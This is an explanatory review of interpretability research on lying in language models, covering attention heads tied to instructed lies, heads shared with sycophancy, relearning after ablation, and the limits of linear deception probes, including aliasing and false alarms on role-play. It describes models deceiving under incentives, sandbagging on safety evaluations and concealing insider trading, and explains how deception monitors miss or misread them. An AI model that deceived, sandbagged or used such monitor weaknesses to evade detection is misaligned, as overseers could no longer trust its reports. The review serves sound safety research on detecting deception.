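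The accounts also involve different components. A suppressor and a backup can offset equal parts of a loss, but ablating the suppressor has a large effect before the primaries are removed and little or none afterwards. Its co-ablation score is therefore negative, and it ranks at the bottom. Co-ablation finds components that take over but misses those that stop opposing the answer.

The second kind may be equally important in the Mary and John circuit. When Gong and colleagues removed the primaries, the total direct contribution of the 133 heads outside both groups rose from −0.77 to 0.39, slightly more than the rise for the eight backups. We can't tell from this total which of the 133 heads changed, but head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, is a likely contributor because it has a steep slope. It also appeared repeatedly in the top eight when they ranked heads by the rise in direct contribution.

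### The disagreement over head 10.6

The two sets of results conflict for some heads. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of head 10.6 tripled, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response for it, measuring a slope of −0.012 with a standard error of 0.007. Head 10.1, another documented backup, also had a slope indistinguishable from zero.

Ahmad and colleagues intervened on heads 9.6 and 9.9, while Gong and colleagues also removed head 10.0. Removing head 10.0 cannot explain the difference in what head 10.6 does, because heads in the same layer read the same input and cannot affect each other's output. Gong and colleagues report head 10.6's direct contribution, whereas Ahmad and colleagues report its total effect, which later heads might partly cancel.

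The type of intervention may matter more. Ahmad and colleagues moved the Name Movers' activations towards their values on a prompt with the names exchanged. After a full swap, the heads still copy a name, but the wrong one. Gong and colleagues set the heads to zero, so they copied no name. If head 10.6 becomes more active when no name has yet been copied, it would respond to zeroing but not to swapping. Its response could still be gradual, but a slope measured by swapping would not show it.

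To decide between these explanations, researchers could apply both interventions to heads 9.6 and 9.9 on the same prompts, in small steps, and record each backup head's direct and total effects. They should also raise the two heads' output slightly above its natural level to test whether the backup heads respond when nothing is damaged.

| Result for head 10.6 | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
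| Contributes less when the Name Movers are strengthened, and steadily more as they are weakened towards zero | A response that is already present in the intact model |
| Does not respond to small changes, then rises sharply on individual prompts | A dormant switch |
| Responds steadily to weakening but not to swapping | A standing response to whether a name has been copied, which swapping cannot reveal |
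| Direct contribution rises under both interventions but total effect does not | Later heads cancel the increase |

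## Have components dedicated to lying been found?

Researchers have found small sets of attention heads that some models need in order to lie on request. But these heads may also serve other tasks. Few experiments have tested this, and the clearest comparisons between tasks are evidence against dedicated lying components.

### Mistakes, instructed lies and deception

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may be wrong, in which case it would give the same answer when asked to be accurate. It may be able to answer "Canberra" but name another city because the prompt tells it to lie. Or it may deceive someone to achieve an aim, without being told to lie. Safety researchers worry most about deception that serves an aim of the model's own rather than one given in the prompt.

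Most experiments use instructed lies, which are much easier to produce. In one condition of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9.38% of the time when lying was merely useful and 87.50% of the time when instructed to lie. The instructed prompt also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) yielded so few spontaneous fabrications that it needed further tests.

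An instructed lie may not involve deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model may treat an instruction to lie as a request to play a deceptive character, with no intent to make anyone believe something false. For example, a user who writes "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" has asked for the lie they receive.

### Forty-six heads in Llama 2

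Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied lies that the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 was instructed to tell. The model judged whether simple statements were true or false. To exclude mistakes, they kept only statements that a smaller Llama model judged correctly with a probability above 85%.

They saved the outputs of the attention heads on an honest prompt and copied them into a run on a lying prompt, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left one head at a time out of this patch and found 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, that lowered accuracy when left out. Patching only those 46 gave 83.0% accuracy on scientific facts, the topic they had used to select the heads. The table shows accuracy on all six topics, including the effect of copying the heads' outputs on the lying prompt into the honest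 run.

| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, patched | Honest prompt, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |

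A model that always answers "True" gets about half of such questions right, so a patch that merely disrupted the lie could raise accuracy to around 50%. Only accuracy well above 50% shows that the patch restored the truthful answer. The last two rows fall short of that, but with another lying prompt, patching the same heads restored accuracy to 89–99% on every topic.

The selection was fairly loose, since a head could qualify by changing the model's answer to just one of 50 statements. Patching the 46 selected heads worked better than patching every head in the five layers, and Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads make the truthful answer less likely.

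With a prompt that asked for answers "in a deceptive manner", patching the heads was enough to restore honest answers but not to produce lies. Copying the heads' honest outputs into the lying run raised accuracy on companies from 2.3% to 97.7%, while copying their lying outputs into the honest run lowered it only from 98.4% to 95.3%.

These experiments show that the heads carry a difference between two prompts, but the prompts differ in their whole instruction. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could concern truth, intent or something more general, such as which answer word to produce. In another prompt, they told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies. This could have helped to separate the possibilities, but the model mostly ignored the instruction and still judged 81.1% of the scientific facts correctly,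 so there was little reversal to locate.

### Twelve heads in Llama 3.1

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, make a stronger claim that some components are dedicated to lying. Using the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1, they compared plain questions with instructions to lie. They focused on the template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat system inserts between the user's question and the model's answer.

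The first experiment used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at intermediate layers by the unembedding matrix, to see which words scored highest at each point. When the model was told to lie about Australia's capital, "Canberra" still scored highest at the question mark. Wrong cities such as "Sydney" first appeared at the template tokens.

Huan and colleagues then zeroed MLP blocks and blocked attention between chosen positions. Zeroing MLP blocks at the template tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. The attention experiments suggested the following sequence:

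1. Around layer 10, the template tokens attend to the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they attend to the words that ask for a lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last position, which produces the first word of the answer, reads the combined information.

As a control, the researchers zeroed the same blocks at the template tokens while the model answered truthfully. This had much less effect, so they concluded that the model uses these positions specifically for lying. But the model also formed its answer several times in advance when telling the truth, so that sign of preparation is not specific to lying. The project page, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), adds that a drop at layer 0 in the last-position experiment is not specific to lying either.

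The truthful control removes both the lie and the extra instruction. A model answering truthfully can retrieve "Canberra" before it reaches the template tokens, but a model told to lie must combine the question with a request to change the answer. It might use the same token positions for any such request, such as naming an Australian city that is not the capital. Huan and colleagues did not test a request of this kind, so their control shows that the positions matter less for plain recall but does not show that they are used only for lying.

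They also searched for individual heads. They zeroed the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head that reduced it most together with the first, and so on. After 12 of the 1,024 heads, the rate of false answers had fallen to the level of ordinary error. They measured lying as

$$P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{instruction to lie})$$

An ablation that made the model produce nonsense would not lower the score, because the score falls only if the right answer becomes more probable.

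The truthful control did not cover these 12 heads. Huan and colleagues give one example to show that head ablation extends to longer answers. With 20 heads zeroed, the model described Jeff Bezos correctly instead of as a cook from New Orleans. Their other tests steered the model along a direction instead of ablating heads. In one, a sales agent had to answer questions about a product's faults, and steering made its answers more honest. The incentive to deceive in these conversations comes from the prompt.

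On MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic questions, accuracy was 61.3% without steering and 59.4% or 59.7% with steering towards honesty. This small loss does not show what zeroing the 12 heads would do. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may overlap with creative or hypothetical thinking.

### One sufficient set among many

Choosing 12 heads from 1,024 by adding one at a time requires 12,222 tests. There are about 2.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of 12, so the search covers almost none of them. It can find a set whose removal stops the lie, but removing other sets may stop it too.

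Suppose a model can lie only if either head A or head B signals that the prompt asked for a lie, and head C suppresses the known answer.

| Heads removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Lie |
| A | Lie |
| B | Lie |
| C | Truth |
| A and B | Truth |

The search would select C and stop, although removing A and B works equally well. A researcher might call C the lying head and never find the heads that detect the instruction. If another head could also replace C, no single removal would have any effect, and the search's first choice would be arbitrary.

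Huan and colleagues kept the earlier heads disabled when testing each new one, so they did test heads jointly. This can reveal a backup for a head already on the list, much as co-ablation does. But they did not search for alternative sets or test whether any of the 12 heads were unnecessary once the others were disabled.

### What else might lying heads do?

A lie on request requires several steps, and a head could matter for any of them. It could detect the instruction, suppress the known answer, or switch between two possible answers. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 under an honest instruction and −1 under an instruction to lie. If 1 stands for the answer "True", the model should output

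$$y = s \cdot t$$

One unit might carry the instruction $s$ and another the answer $y$, which is reversed on lying prompts. With equal numbers of true and false statements, $s$ averages 1 on honest prompts and −1 on lying prompts, while $y$ averages 0 on both. Comparing average activations would therefore find the instruction unit but miss the answer unit.

Neither unit need be specific to lying. The same formula describes a question about whether an object is on someone's left or right, with $s$ indicating whose viewpoint to take. To separate the possible roles, researchers could remove the heads and test other tasks:

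| Possible role | Task that removal should also harm |
|---|---|
| Detects an instruction to depart from the usual answer | Answering in another language on request |
| Suppresses the known answer | Naming an Australian city that is not the capital |
| Switches between two answers | Answering from the viewpoint of someone sitting opposite |
| Serves only lying | None of these |

This would fill in part of a specificity matrix in which lying is one of several tasks. The experiments by Campbell and colleagues and by Huan and colleagues provide only the entries for lying, plus a truthful control for the blocks at the template tokens.

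### Rotation in lying and in spatial reasoning

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did compare lying with a spatial task, but they looked at the geometry of activations rather than the effect of removing heads. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, once under an honest prompt and once under a lying prompt. The two resulting directions were nearly parallel in early layers and nearly opposite in late ones. Campbell and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in Llama 2.

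A reversal is likely given the formula above. The average of $y$ on true statements minus its average on false ones is $s - (-s) = 2s$, which is 2 under the honest instruction and −2 under the lying one. Any late layer that represents the upcoming answer should therefore show opposite directions under the two instructions, whatever the reason for the reversal.

To measure the rotation, Yang and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity $c$ of the two directions at each layer, which is 1 if they are parallel and −1 if they are opposite. Their measure is the largest drop from a layer $i$ in the first half of the network to a layer $j$ in the second half:

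$$r = \max_{i,\,j}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

In the spatial task, Alice and Bob sit opposite each other, and the model must identify which side of the table an object is on from Bob's view. In the control, it must do the same from Alice's view. The results table gives averages over many prompts, with p-values from a test that shuffled the labels.

| Task | Average rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | < 0.0001 |
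| Spatial viewpoint | 1.40 | < 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a wrong user | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary error | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Rotation was almost as large for the spatial task as for lying, so it is not specific to deception. The result for agreement is weaker than its average suggests, because shuffled labels often gave a rotation at least as large. The measure takes the largest drop, so noise also produces positive values. Ordinary error was expected to show no rotation, but its rotation was significant. Yang and colleagues argue that a single direction describes the activations for ordinary error poorly.

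Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of selected heads in an honest run with averages from lying runs. Replacing the outputs of a handful of heads both shifted the model towards lying and produced rotation, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect. The most influential heads were in layers 13 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the region where Huan and colleagues had found important heads. Yang and colleagues did not test these heads on the spatial task, so the tasks may share a geometric pattern without sharing heads.

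Other results suggest that Llama represents the instruction to lie separately from whether it succeeds in lying. When it failed to lie as instructed, its activations still resembled those of successful lies along the direction that separated honest from lying prompts, but resembled those of honest answers along another direction.

In a test of implicit lying, the model had a role and a goal but no instruction to deceive. For example, it played a Volkswagen salesman whom a customer asked about the rigged emissions tests. Rotation appeared here too. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish three kinds of response from how activations changed across layers, a task on which guessing gives 33%:

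| Training examples | Accuracy on instructed lies | Accuracy on implicit lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 90% | 68% |
| Implicit | 76% | 82% |

The patterns partly transfer between settings, but this evidence is correlational. The patching experiment tested only lies the model was instructed to tell, and the salesman's goal still came from the prompt.

### Heads shared with sycophancy

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the heads involved in lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) and judging whether statements are true. Pandey ranked heads separately for each task by how much their output differed between two conditions.

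In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 attention heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for judging statements. Sycophancy and instructed lying shared 6 of their top 15 heads in that model and 25 of their top 34 in Qwen3 8B, where about one would be expected by chance. In patching experiments, connections between heads also had similar effects across the three tasks.

Pandey then zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma. The model's agreement with users who were wrong rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true and false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which helps the model resist pressure from users. If heads that take part in lying also help a model resist pressure, removing them to prevent lies could make it less honest by making it agree more often with users who are wrong.

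However, the heads' role differs between models. In Qwen3 8B, the intact model always agreed with the user, and zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Gemma could judge statements just as well without heads that ranked highly for that task, so a high rank does not mean that the model needs the head. The ablations measured sycophancy and judgement but not instructed lying, so they do not show whether removing these heads would stop a model from lying.

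In two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, copying clean activations into the shared heads partly restored the right behaviour, but replacing their outputs with averages did no more harm than replacing those of random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, with other components acting as backups. The same result would occur if the heads could influence the output but the model did not depend on them. A researcher would have to disable the suspected backups as well to distinguish between these explanations.

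### Heads that support deception under incentives

The best evidence for reusable deception heads comes from Merrill and Srivastava's *The Point of No Return* (2026). They placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception was useful but never requested: a card game, directions through a maze, investment advice, car sales and a job negotiation. Each model wrote out its reasoning before acting. They generated 50 continuations from various points and found sentences after which deception became much more likely.

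The researchers patched attention-head outputs from an honest alternative into a deceptive sentence and measured how much this reduced the sentence's probability. They selected between 8 and 128 heads per model using only the card game. Depending on the model, patching these heads reduced the probability by 45.5–75.4% in the card game and by 30.7–77.3% in the other four situations. Patching random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

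The heads therefore matter across quite different forms of deception, but they may help the model choose between plans in general, deceptive or not. Merrill and Srivastava did not test choices between two honest plans, and they propose studying whether errors and unsafe plans share mechanisms. They also labeled actions, not intent, so any move off the shortest path in the maze counts as deceptive, even a mistake. Adding an honest direction at the selected heads of one model reduced deception only from 63.0% to 51.9%, though they applied it to just the first 50 tokens.

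| Study | Kind of falsehood | Heads altered | Other tasks tested with these heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Instructed lies | 46 replaced | Other topics and lying prompts |
| Huan and colleagues | Instructed lies | 12 zeroed | One longer lie, with 20 heads zeroed |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructed lies | Up to 30 replaced | None |
| Pandey | Agreement with wrong users | 13 zeroed in Gemma | True and false statements |
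| Merrill and Srivastava | Deception under incentives | 8 to 128 replaced | Four other forms of deception |

None of these experiments produces deception that serves a goal the model already had. They also don't remove the heads needed for instructed lying and then measure performance on unrelated tasks that also require the model to change its answer.

### Relearning after ablation

*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) reports that DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, could lie again after its lying components were removed, and interprets this as evidence that other components had the ability all along. The falsehoods were statements that GPT-4 had written for a training set, so the experiment is more about learning to produce false text than about deceiving anyone.

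Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to divide the activity of two MLP blocks into features, and scored each feature by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{maximum activation on deceptive text}}{\text{average activation on truthful text}}$$

In each of ten cycles, Kapelko disabled up to 50 high-scoring features and then trained the model on deceptive text for five passes through the data. The deception score fell sharply each time features were disabled and rose again during training, often to a higher level than before. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

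This recovery is relearning, a different process from self-repair.

| | Self-repair | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | In the same run as the ablation | Over further training |
| Weights | Unchanged | Updated |
| Examples of the lost behaviour | Not needed | Needed in the training data |
| What it reveals | How the existing components respond to the loss | What the remaining network can learn |

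Training could restore an ability even if a single component had been responsible for it, because the weight updates can build a replacement. The recovery is therefore not evidence that the original model had redundant components for deception. The immediate fall in the score is only weak evidence against redundancy, because the score measures features rather than answers and the ablation disables the highest-scoring features.

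The score is also a poor guide to which features concern deception, because it compares a maximum with an average. A feature with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4 on both kinds of text scores 4/1 = 4, although it doesn't distinguish them. Kapelko acknowledges that ablating random features would have been a useful control. Most of the rise in perplexity occurred while the model was training on deceptive text, and repeating that training without ablation would show how much of the rise comes from the training alone.

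The experiment suggests that removing features may not prevent a behaviour from returning if later training rewards it. To test for redundancy, a researcher would have to check the model's answers after the ablation but before any further training.

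## Does a direction that separates honest from deceptive text represent deception?

Researchers can try to detect lies without knowing which attention heads produce them. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, to distinguish honest responses from deceptive ones. Most probes are linear, so they measure how far an activation extends along one direction. A direction that separates honest from deceptive training examples may represent deception, or it may represent something else that differs between the two groups.

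### Fitting the direction

Much of the work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the procedure:

1. Write two system prompts. One asks the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other asks it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
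2. After each prompt, insert the same statement as the model's response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The model reads this response but does not write it.
3. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the response except the last five. Without its ending, the statement could still turn out true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which prompt came before the response.

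For an activation $x$, the regression computes

$$P(\text{deceptive prompt} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ is the deception direction, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the threshold. The researcher scores a new response by averaging over its tokens.

The probe cannot learn from the wording of the response, since it is the same in both conditions. But the training data contain no lies that the model chose to tell, and the labels record only which instruction the prompt contained.

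The case for the method is that the direction transfers to situations unlike the training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in several such situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, where AUROC is the probability that a deceptive response scores higher than an honest one. A probe that detected only the words "deceptive person" would not be expected to give high scores to responses that conceal insider trading, so these results suggest that the direction captures something common to quite different forms of deception.

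Other tests have found weaker transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a transferred probe reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each test's own examples reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even when restricted to 100 dimensions. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate the classes, but the direction used by the transferred probe did not fully carry over.

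### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu shows how a probe can be perfectly accurate on its training data even though it remains unclear what the probe measures. In the experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a code of two letters that changes on every trial, so no letter always stands for the same value.

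| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies would get exactly the same probe by training it to predict the prescribed answer, because the true bit and the prescribed answer always match in those conversations. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing".

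For rivals the labels are opposites. The probe's AUROC for truth is the probability that a rival trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher than one with a true bit of 0. When we measure the prescribed answer instead, the two groups trade places, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

On rival trials, a truth AUROC of 0.1 is the same finding as a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9, whatever the model does, because the two labels are opposite.

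A two-unit example shows how the probe can go wrong. The first unit is 1 or −1 according to the true bit, and the second is 3 or −3 according to the prescribed answer. On ally trials, the difference-in-means direction is (2, 6), which mostly follows the second unit because its activations are larger. With equal numbers of ally and rival trials, the second unit averages zero for each value of the true bit, so the direction is (2, 0).

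| User and true bit | Units | Score of ally-fitted probe | Score of mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, 1 | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Ally, 0 | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Rival, 1 | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Rival, 0 | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

The probe fitted on ally trials ranks the rival trials in exactly the wrong order, even though the first unit encodes the truth on every trial. Fitting on both ally and rival trials works because, as in a factorial design, the data include every combination of role and truth.

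Jayabahu found this pattern in Gemma 2 9B after rewarding the model for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In the evaluation, the trained model answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, while the mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the true bit perfectly, but a researcher who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

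Aliasing makes this reversal possible but does not guarantee it. In one Llama 3.1 8B run and one Mistral 7B run, the model learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The ally-fitted probes for these models had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The researcher could not have predicted from the ally trials which outcome would occur.

The mixed-fitted probe also had more training data, about 700 examples compared with 350 for the ally-fitted probe, and its data included correctly labelled rival trials. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. Developers may also lack labelled examples of deception from a model they have not yet caught deceiving anyone.

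Another limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may only detect a stored copy of the input. In another version of the task, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed-fitted probe for Gemma then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas it could detect a stated bit by layer 4. This delay is evidence against direct copying. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, so the main result covers only truths that the prompt supplies.

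### Aliasing in instruction pairs

The same ambiguity affects probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, because "the prompt asked for deception" and "the model lied" can be nearly the same label. Let $d_H$ and $d_D$ be the rates at which the model lies under the honest and the deceptive instruction. With equally many examples of each, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

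$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_H) + d_D\big]$$

If a model lies 5% of the time when instructed to be honest and 80% of the time when instructed to deceive, the label for the instruction matches the label for whether the model lied on 87.5% of examples. If the model always obeys, the two labels match on every example, and the data cannot show which one the probe has learned.

To test for this, Jayabahu inserted responses that gave no value for the bit, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one. Jayabahu also tested how well other probes ranked responses to the deceptive instruction by whether the model had lied. Only two of the five test sets had enough examples of each outcome, and the AUROCs on those two were 0.607 and 0.080. Recognizing the instruction is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects lies. The transfer results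 from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues are better evidence because they come from situations where the model behaved deceptively.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare probe scores across prompts or stages of training to see whether a model's representation of truth has changed. But if they fit a new probe for each condition, a change in the score may come from the probe rather than the model.

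Jayabahu distinguished between these possibilities using 15 versions of a system prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe on one reference version and froze it. For each of the other 14 versions, Jayabahu applied the frozen probe and also fitted a new one on ally trials.

| | Refitted probes | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Range of truth AUROCs on rival trials | 0.080–1.000 | 0.875–1.000 |
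| AUROC for the prompt with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Accuracy on allies for that prompt | 100% | 100% |

Some prompts appear to reverse the model's representation of truth when measured with the refitted probes, but none do with the frozen probe. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores either. Under two of the prompts, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

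A frozen probe can fail too. When Jayabahu applied directions from the task with a stated bit to the task with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Only the frozen probe tests whether the original direction still works, since refitting can use any direction that does. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results.

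### Instructed and spontaneous deception

A monitor in ordinary use has to catch deception that nobody requested. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a fact and asked a question about it. The instructed prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate an answer or to omit the fact. The spontaneous prompts gave it an incentive to deceive without telling it to.

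Luikham calculated a deception direction for each setting from the activations on response tokens. At layer 35, the cosine between the two directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. The directions from the two settings are clearly related, but those for fabrication are still about 59 degrees apart.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. The table gives their AUROCs.

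| Training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The gap was much wider when the probes were used to classify the kind of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of the honest responses in the spontaneous data, but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous examples and tested on instructed ones correctly classified 94% of the honest responses, all of the fabrications and 92% of the omissions.

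Differences in labelling may explain part of this. Luikham labelled instructed responses by what the prompt had requested, so a probe could succeed on them by recognizing the instruction, which the spontaneous prompts lack. Another language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, labelled the spontaneous responses by judging what they said. Luikham suggests that these noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on features peculiar to one setting. Alternatively, spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe trained to find them also works on more obvious cases.

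These results come from one model and from scenarios that GPT-5 mini wrote. On 120 responses that Luikham also rated by hand, the judge's ratings matched Luikham's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. The judge sometimes counted a missing detail as an omission even when the response contained everything the user had asked for.

### Detection and steering

If a direction represents deception and the model uses it, adding the direction to the residual stream should make the model more deceptive, and subtracting it should make the model more honest. Luikham tested this by steering the model in layers 19 to 32, and a judge scored each response for fabrication from 0 to 100.

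| Prompts | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to fabricate, direction subtracted | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Incentive to fabricate, direction added | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |

For fabrication, the instructed direction changed behaviour more than the spontaneous direction in both settings, although probes had transferred better from the spontaneous setting. But for omission, the spontaneous direction changed behaviour slightly more on prompts with an incentive to omit.

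Steering can also change a response for reasons unrelated to deception. Luikham's judge had rated some spontaneous responses as fabrications. Subtracting random directions made 35% of these responses honest, compared with 97% for the instructed direction and 86% for the spontaneous direction, all of the same length.

The best token positions for detecting deception and for influencing it also differed. Luikham's most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, but probes trained on spontaneous deception at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604, compared with 0.981 on the response tokens.

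Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in the Gemma model that always deceived rivals. The mixed-fitted direction predicted the true bit perfectly, but adding it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, varying the strength of the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers on trials with a true bit of 1 between 16% and 93%, while varying the strength of the mixed-fitted direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. Even the larger effect doesn't show that the model uses a representation of truth, because adding the same direction on every trial may just favour one answer.

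The direction that best detects deception may not be the best one for controlling it. Suppose deception raises unit A and has no effect on unit B, while changes of topic raise or lower both units by the same amount. The best detector is A − B, because the subtraction cancels the effect of topic. But adding this direction to the model's activations would lower B as well as raise A, although deception changes only A.

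### Different kinds of deception

The word "deception" covers bluffs, evasions, concealment and lies, and one direction may not work for all of them. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the training facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of system prompts explained 71.0%.

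They then wrote a pair of prompts for each of 16 types of deception and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table compares the prompts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with the pair that worked best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Original prompts | Best type |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
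| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the last column are optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance for all ten datasets, the average was 0.721. They also generated new data for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the original on 12 types but ranked among the top three on only eight, so knowing the type helps, but not reliably. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so here too the activations contained the information.

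An AUROC of 0.374 means that the probe more often gave the higher score to the honest response. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when the model departs from what its role requires. If so, it would score honest answers as deceptive whenever the role calls for a lie, much as the ally-fitted probe reverses on rival trials. Jayabahu cites this result but does not claim that aliasing caused it.

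Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement, because changing the prompts matters far more than changing the facts. But a probe that detected only the role or tone set by the prompt would show the same pattern. As Jayabahu points out, Natarajan and colleagues scored all the probes on the same fixed data, so the 70.6% measures differences between probes rather than changes in the model's representation of deception.

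### Innocent falsehoods

A probe that detects intent should not flag false statements that a model makes without trying to mislead anyone. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the original probes for Llama 3.3 70B on such cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained one on instruction pairs and the other on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

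In some tests the model made false statements as part of a joke or game, such as describing the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines in a round of "wrong answers only". In others it repeated someone else's lie. It recited a student's false excuse for late work as an actor in rehearsal, and translated an employee's false claim of illness into Spanish. All of these responses counted as honest, so each alarm was a false positive.

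| Task | False alarms, instruction-pair probe | False alarms, role-playing probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes do not detect the intent to deceive, and may instead respond to role-play, false content or text about deception. False content alone is an unlikely explanation, because the probes responded differently to recital and translation even though the researchers built both tasks from deceptive responses in the same dataset. The framing seems to matter as well, since only recital involves speaking the lie in character.

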